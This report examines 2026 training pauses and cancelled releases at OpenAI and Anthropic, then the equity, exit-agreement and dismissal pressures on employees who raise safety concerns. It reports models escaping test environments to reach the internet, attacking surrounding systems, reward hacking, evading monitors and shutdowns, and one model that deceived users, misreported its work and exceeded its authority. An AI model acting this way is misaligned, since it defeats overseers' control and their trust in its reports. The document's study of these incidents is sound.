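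It began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (quoted in Franzen, 2026).

OpenAI had some evidence that the delay had helped. Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the models could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of attempts when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed these tests after the attack, so they were better suited to catching a repeat of it than a new kind of failure.

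### Anthropic's pause

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the tester could measure their full ability. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a different test, which had internet access by design.

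Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it built a classifier that automatically blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check their environments before each test and monitor the models during it.

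By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic's post says that outside tests have restarted, although Gizmodo reported that the company hadn't said when they would. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company used the announcement to repeat its call for the whole industry to slow down.

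Anthropic did not say how much this pause cost. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the pause as smaller than OpenAI's. That seems right, since it covered particular environments, while OpenAI's covered all reinforcement learning on a group of models. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5.

Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release hadn't revealed how badly misaligned its models were. Safety staff can't argue for stopping a launch over a fault that their tests don't find.

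### OpenAI's second pause

About three weeks after OpenAI resumed its large training run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the July attack had proved insufficient. This time the company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October.

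According to an unconfirmed account in Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That would be far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. The article may be machine-written, so this is weak evidence, but OpenAI did say it had improved its shutdown systems before restarting. The failed "kill switch" that Robinson cited when he resigned may have been this automatic shutdown.

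During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and blocked internet access for the models in training. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A route that is harder to exploit may still exist, and the agents in July had spent weeks working on theirs.

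OpenAI disclosed most of this in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

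Despite the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its list of releases. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are faster, cheaper models related to Astra, and OpenAI trained them with similar methods, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. But on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that researchers had flagged the model's behaviour during internal testing.

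OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

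Jain said the new model gave up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This was an improvement, but persistence had also been part of the problem in the Hugging Face attack. By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up a selling point it could have used at a conference shortly afterwards.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after cancelling its predecessor and days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model scored 5.2% higher than the original GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public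 with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Filters don't make a model more honest about its own work, so the most important results for GPT-6.2 are its scores on the evaluations where GPT-6.1 did badly.

### Delays without a known incident

Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months, longer than any of OpenAI's pauses. But the public knows about the delay mainly from Zuckerberg, who was arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Outsiders don't know what Meta's tests had found or who asked for the delay, so they can't tell how much of it was due to safety and how much to the ordinary work of finishing a product.

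Anthropic postponed its next model in November, and this delay is better documented because the company gave dates. On that schedule, early training had still not begun in December 2026. Amodei denied that a particular risk had prompted the delay, so it is the closest thing in 2026 to a company slowing down simply because it thought slower was safer. But the summer's incidents had happened only a few months before, and he had cited them among his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

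### What made the companies stop

The stops with a known trigger fall into two groups.

| Stop in 2026 | What revealed the problem | Harm to outsiders before the stop | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rollback, February | Anthropic's staff saw reward hacking | None known | Three days of training discarded |
| Anthropic's environment freeze, April | Staff and monitors couldn't keep up | None known | About a month |
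| OpenAI's first pause | A security alert, after the attack | Yes | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Delay of Astra, August | OpenAI's capability tests | None from Astra | Under four weeks |
| Anthropic's summer pause | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Yes | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | A model's escape during training | OpenAI says it contained the incident | 11 days |
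| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal alignment tests | None from this model | Cancelled; a successor came in November |

Staff warnings best explain the February rollback, the April freeze, the delay of Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, staff found a problem and the company acted before the model or work in question had harmed anyone outside the company. Another example is the pause in access to the long-running model that only OpenAI employees could use, though the model had already posted on a public website.

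These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes listen to their testers. They are weaker evidence that testers have any power, because leaders agreed with them each time. They don't show what would have happened if Jain's team had wanted to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and Altman had wanted to launch it.

Public incidents caused the two summer pauses. OpenAI had evidence in May that its agents were getting around their restrictions, but it did not pause frontier training until after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found its own three incidents because OpenAI had described one. If OpenAI had kept its part in the attack secret, Anthropic might have continued testing in the same way for months. That is a practical reason to make companies report incidents promptly, whatever one thinks of their motives.

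The incidents probably also influenced the two later decisions about Astra. OpenAI delayed the first model less than three weeks after discovering the July attack, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during its second pause. A model that exceeded its authority must have looked more dangerous in September than in June. The February and April stops are therefore the clearest examples of internal caution, but Anthropic published its account of them only after it had a public failure to explain.

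There is little evidence of pressure from governments. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the Astra delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which suggests that officials didn't order it. OpenAI's second pause followed reports that its agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks on US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. But the pause, which OpenAI counts as 11 days, began on the weekend of the escape, so the escape looks like the immediate cause. Fear of new laws may still have made executives more cautious, and they would have little reason to say so.

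Investors could have pushed the companies to stop or to continue. OpenAI was raising money and had postponed its listing, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so neither wanted another embarrassing accident, but both also needed to show that their products were improving. No public evidence connects any of these stops to an investor's demand.

### Why scaling continued

A frontier company works on several models at once, so when it suspends training on its next model, it can still launch those it has finished, as OpenAI did with Sol and Luna. Customers see new products as usual, and most of the revenue keeps coming in.

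Most of the stops also covered only part of the training process. The two companies' summer announcements describe pauses in reinforcement learning, tests and research use, but no halt to pretraining. A company can continue pretraining and do the reinforcement learning once its new safeguards are ready. The finished model is then delayed by less than the length of the pause if other work would have taken that time anyway.

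The repairs also make further scaling possible. OpenAI couldn't safely run stronger agents on systems that its existing agents could break out of, so it needed better barriers even if it cared only about its own products. It wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and it set conditions to meet before training more capable models. Someone who thinks the next generation is safe to build with better containment will call the slowdown and repairs responsible, but to someone who thinks nobody should build that generation yet, they look more like preparation for building it.

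All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's stops in 2026 were also too short for either company to lose its place at the frontier. A pause of 11 days or even six weeks is much shorter than the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimates they have over freely downloadable models. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to a better and much cheaper version in less than three months, despite a pause and a cancelled model in between.

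## What employees stand to lose: equity, contracts and jobs

In several of the stops of 2026, leaders acted on a warning from their staff. Staff are less likely to press such a warning, and much less likely to repeat it in public, if doing so could cost them most of their wealth. Nobody has to threaten them, because anyone who understands their own pay can work out how much they could lose.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). A few highly paid researchers probably raise that average, so a typical employee may get much less.

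### An invented example

Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after 18 months. If the share price hasn't changed, she keeps shares worth $1.5 million and forfeits the other $2.5 million.

An employee who resigned over safety concerns would forfeit the same amount of unvested equity as if she left to join a rival or look after a sick parent. Unvested equity therefore discourages people from resigning for any reason. It also discourages employees from criticising the company in public, because they would normally lose their unvested shares if the company dismissed them.

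A grant is usually a fixed number of shares, so the cost of leaving rises with the share price. If the shares had tripled, she would own $4.5 million in shares and forfeit $7.5 million.

What happens to the $1.5 million she has already earned depends on the company's other terms:

| Terms | If she leaves quietly | If she leaves and criticises the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vesting | Keeps $1.5 million | Keeps $1.5 million |
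| Company can cancel vested equity | Keeps $1.5 million | May lose all of it |
| Company can exclude her from tender offers | Can sell when the company arranges a sale | Owns $1.5 million on paper but may be unable to sell |
| Shares trade on a stock exchange | Can sell after any lock-up | Can sell after any lock-up |

The power to cancel vested equity is the harshest of these terms, because it makes pay an employee has already earned depend on her silence. An employee excluded from tender offers keeps her equity, but if the company stays private for ten years, she may have to wait that long to sell it and buy a house.

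Once the shares are listed and the lock-up (a period when insiders may not sell) has ended, the company no longer chooses who can sell. She still doesn't get back the $2.5 million. If her warning cut the share price by 10% before she sold, she would lose another $150,000, and colleagues with more shares would lose more.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed it and broke its terms. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Piper (2024) revealed these terms on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

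Because signers were forbidden to mention the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had signed away the right to complain.

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May, Altman apologised on X. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

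Four days later, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. A letter to departing staff told them to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who ran personnel, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 for the company that held employees' equity. These allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of anyone who didn't sign a release or was dismissed, and to decide who could join a tender offer.

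Altman's signature shows that he approved these powers. It doesn't prove that he knew how OpenAI was using them, since chief executives may not closely read the long documents they sign. Kwon's position is more awkward because he signed a letter that explicitly stated the threat. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

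OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI replied that it required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One man refused and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him a different version. In it, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his equity, but said he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

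On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents and released most former employees from theirs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, and it didn't say how many of these agreements there were. Companies tend to negotiate such terms with senior people, so the exception may cover some of the former employees who know the most.

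Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, then wrote publicly that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. On 4 June he was among the named signatories of the Right to Warn letter. His case is the clearest evidence that the threat worked, because he spoke out soon after OpenAI withdrew it.

### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity he was giving up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up. The New York Times later put the equity at about $1.7 million. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at "nearly $2 million".

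These figures are compatible because the shares had no public price. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, they would have had about $300,000 left.

Piper wrote that he had to surrender the money, as he had expected when he refused to sign. But OpenAI's letter of 23 May covered people who hadn't signed, so he appears to have risked the equity for several weeks without losing it. The risk was still real, because he decided before any journalist had reported the terms.

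Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI by refusing, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him. He wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it. Another user asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than giving the money to charity. An employee who plans to donate most of their equity, as many at Anthropic have pledged to do, could see the planned donation as a respectable reason to stay quiet.

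### Who could sell shares

OpenAI's May 2024 letter covered the cancellation of equity but not who could sell it. In late May, a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude anyone from a tender offer, and if so, when. He hadn't received an answer by 11 June, when CNBC published *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

OpenAI had held three tender offers by then. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares each, while former employees could sell up to $2 million, usually months later. Someone with $9 million of vested shares could sell them all while employed, but less than a quarter of them in the next sale after leaving. Former employees who worked for competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same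 information, which could include unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. That is a good reason to keep competitors' staff out of the same sale, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for other former employees.

OpenAI could also buy out any former employee at "Fair Market Value" whenever it chose. Staff had signed tax forms that valued their units at $0 when they were granted, and some feared that the company could take the units for nothing. The value at grant needn't determine the buyout price years later, and OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at $0. It also said that all eligible former employees had been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, whatever they had signed. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever kept a critic out of a sale, but former staff had no way to know that it never would.

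Later that month, CNBC reported that OpenAI had announced the same sales limit for current and former staff. But former employees were still at a disadvantage that December, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that everybody could sell up to $10 million, but that current employees had priority if too many people wanted to sell. OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million in sales. Sellers also needed to have received their shares more than two years earlier, so recent recruits generally couldn't take part.

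### Exit terms at other companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them in June, after the scandal at OpenAI, because they conflicted with its mission. He also regretted that some agreements were unclear about whether people could mention that they existed, and promised the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

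A severance agreement offers extra money in return for silence, so an employee who refuses it keeps everything already earned. That is much milder than what OpenAI did, but it can still keep criticism private for years. Meta invoked such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, when she published a critical memoir. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. She hadn't worked on AI safety, but her case shows that a company may enforce such a clause long after an employee has left. Less is known about the exit terms that Meta and xAI give their AI researchers.

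Google DeepMind has used non-compete agreements in Britain that stop people who leave from joining a rival. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that the agreements lasted six months for some staff and up to a year for some senior researchers. Google kept paying them during that time. It said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to get out of the agreements.

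A non-compete doesn't stop anyone from criticising Google, and the pay makes it easier to leave without another job. But a year is a long time in a field where a company's lead lasts months, and a person on paid leave may still owe the employer a duty of loyalty. Colleagues in California are less restricted because the state generally doesn't enforce non-competes.

### Confidentiality, visas and the job market

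Confidentiality agreements affect nearly everyone in the industry. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant had signed at least three with OpenAI and thought them perfectly reasonable because they covered only what he learned from the company. Another replied that many people find the limits so unclear that they say almost nothing.

Foreign researchers who are dismissed could lose their right to stay in the country as well as their salary. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that only 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States. Many of the others now have permanent residence or citizenship, so the share who depend on an employer to stay is smaller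 than the remaining 63%. There is no well-known case of a frontier company using a visa to punish a critic.

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. A researcher who falls out with one can try the others, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, but that won't help someone who thinks they are all behaving recklessly. Universities and non-profit evaluators have less computing power and rarely see a model before it is finished, so leaving a company can mean giving up the experiments that made the job worthwhile.

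Speaking out may also cost an objector's friends at work money. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 put a sale of employee shares in doubt. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to go ahead, or at least not at that price. An employee who goes to the press just before a sale may have the same effect. It is hard to measure how often concern for colleagues keeps anyone quiet.

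### Coxon's equity

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. That implies he joined around May 2026, earlier than the July date in the report that paddo relayed. He hasn't said how much the equity was worth. If he had an ordinary four-year grant, he would have received about an eighth of it by staying two more months.

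He argued that he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a scandal at Anthropic might help OpenAI. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility in the same posts, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote those shares.

### Whether the pressure has eased

Companies have since let new employees earn their first shares sooner. Technology companies usually make new employees wait 12 months before any equity vests, a rule called a cliff. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025 and abolished it for new employees that December, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). xAI made a similar change. OpenAI reportedly wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity. Nusca attributes the change to competition between companies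 for researchers, which in this case made it easier for staff to object.

Andrew Ho, quoted in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), benefited from the shorter wait. He left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares, and would presumably have left with no shares under a 12-month cliff. But he can't sell them until OpenAI has gone public and a lock-up has ended, and the company has postponed its listing until at least 2027. Although the shares are a large part of his wealth, he said publicly that frontier companies were overvalued. His criticism was about money, not safety, but it shows that people sometimes speak against their own financial interest.

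Private share sales have also grown. In August 2025 current and former OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares, as Fortune (2025) reported, nearly four times what SoftBank had offered to buy the previous year. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, some sellers put their remaining shares into charitable funds. A person with several million dollars can afford to resign on principle, but they may also have far more still to vest, and people get used to being rich, so wealth may not make them bolder.

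Anthropic's listing goes further by letting staff sell vested shares without the company's permission after any lock-up. But most of the grants held by recent hires have not yet vested.

Rivals will often replace the equity that a researcher forfeits. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, although a Meta executive disputed that such offers were common. The researcher in the invented example might therefore recover her $2.5 million if she is willing to help a competitor build the same technology.

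The old terms didn't keep people at OpenAI either. Many of its long-term safety staff left in 2024, but most said little about why. In 2026, Hubinger and Marks said alarming things in public and kept their jobs, though by then their chief executive was saying similar things. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter asking for ways to slow AI development, but almost a quarter of the people on its launch-day list still withheld their names.

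## What happened to people who raised alarms

Signing a letter that the company has endorsed is less risky than criticising the company alone. Even so, Jasmine Wang, who signed the July letter, lost her job at OpenAI about two months later, and she and the company disagree about why. Most of the known dismissals involve a similar dispute, in which the company gives a reason unrelated to the alarm and the employee calls it false or exaggerated. Other people who raised alarms resigned, and a few kept their jobs. Timnit Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

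### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", an early argument against scaling from inside a company that was doing it. They argued that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text nobody has checked, and write so fluently that readers think the models understand what they write.

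In November a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they objected to, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women, saying that Google's diversity work achieved nothing and that colleagues should stop writing documents for it. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately because the email to the group was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

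Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had threatened to leave and the company had respected her decision. He added that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Her colleagues replied that just under half of Google's papers were submitted for review with a day's notice or less. Reuters then reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive subjects that year, and had told at least one team to "strike a positive tone".

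Google's account is hard to read as describing a voluntary resignation, since Gebru had proposed to negotiate a departure date and Google chose one for her. It is less clear why Google wanted her gone. Within about two weeks, she had refused an order about a paper, set conditions for her managers and criticised the company's diversity efforts to a large group. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distrust her departure had caused and promised a review.

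Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru publicly and, according to Axios, used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against her. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account, saying someone had used it to copy thousands of files and share them with outside accounts. It dismissed her on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both explanations could be true, because an employee who collects evidence against an employer usually has to copy the employer's documents, which gives the company a reason to dismiss her.

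### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the previous year arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, they pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, the leaders were angry with him, and HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

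In April 2024, several months after the warning, OpenAI dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such systems by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already made that timetable public. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

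OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaking at the same time. Izmailov is not reported to have taken a complaint to the board, so his dismissal gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it was enforcing a rule. Aschenbrenner doesn't deny sending out the document, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for doing the same, which only the company's records could show.

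### Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, complained to more outsiders than anyone else in these cases, and did so while still employed there. On 1 December 2023 he reported what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's security reporting system closed the case the same day and suggested that he tell OpenAI. He told OpenAI on 9 December, heard nothing, and five days later posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model.

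Jones's manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why. Jones deleted it and says he never got the explanation. On 30 January 2024, days after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift had spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI said that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their safety filters.

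Jones then complained about harmful images that appeared even when nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Designer sometimes added a sexualised image of a woman when a user had typed only "car accident". On 6 March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to take the tool off the market until it was safer. CNBC reported two days later that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the prompts he had highlighted.

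Microsoft publicly thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended its internal channels to him, which he had already used. Microsoft suppressed a warning by ordering him to delete his post, but firing him would have been far more serious and would have drawn more attention to his complaint. He was also criticising a minor product that Microsoft could fix by blocking a few words, so his case doesn't show how the company would treat an engineer who wanted it to stop selling a valuable one.

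### Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had told colleagues that she feared it would harm users, that OpenAI couldn't adequately keep adult content from teenagers, and that its protections against child sexual exploitation weren't good enough. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

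OpenAI reportedly fired Beiermeister, a safety VP, for sexual discrimination against a male colleague (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, say she was fired within weeks of her objections and treat the dismissal as part of a pattern, but they concede that almost no one could prove it was retaliation.

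OpenAI later shelved adult mode, so her objection looks reasonable, but that doesn't settle whether she discriminated against a colleague. Neither side has published the date of the colleague's complaint. If he complained before she objected to adult mode, retaliation would be harder to believe, though OpenAI could still have treated her more harshly than others because of her objection.

### Three researchers and their Signal chats

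At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been campaigning for companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, because it is one of the few ways to see what a model is planning. He had shared a proposal on this with colleagues, a senior executive and a board member.

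They had also criticised the company and its industry in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Korbak added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the leak. Its security staff asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

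They describe the reasons they heard that day differently:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says he shared his proposal with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
- Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "No other reasons were given and nothing was put in writing," he wrote, as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
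- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

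OpenAI replied that each of them had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company cited a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgave honest mistakes. It didn't describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It told the Journal that Wang's access itself wasn't the problem, and that employees' use of Signal was unapproved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

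OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages make it harder to rule anyone out. But Korbak says many people in Silicon Valley use them as a basic precaution, and OpenAI had assigned him to work with the outsiders he was accused of communicating with improperly. The company may have evidence that would change this assessment, but until it describes the breach, the public can't judge whether the punishment was proportionate.

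In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to set out how employees may work with them. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations it signed in November. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the other three, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

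As soon as the news broke, before the three researchers had told their side, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them.

### The outcomes side by side

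The table adds some better-known people who resigned or stayed, and Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026.

| Person | Date | Concern | How they raised it | Outcome | Company's explanation | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Dec 2020 | Large language models; diversity | Paper; internal email | Dismissed, or resigned | It accepted her resignation | Founded the research institute DAIR |
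| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Feb 2021 | Discrimination; Gebru's exit | Public criticism | Dismissed | She took confidential files | Hugging Face |
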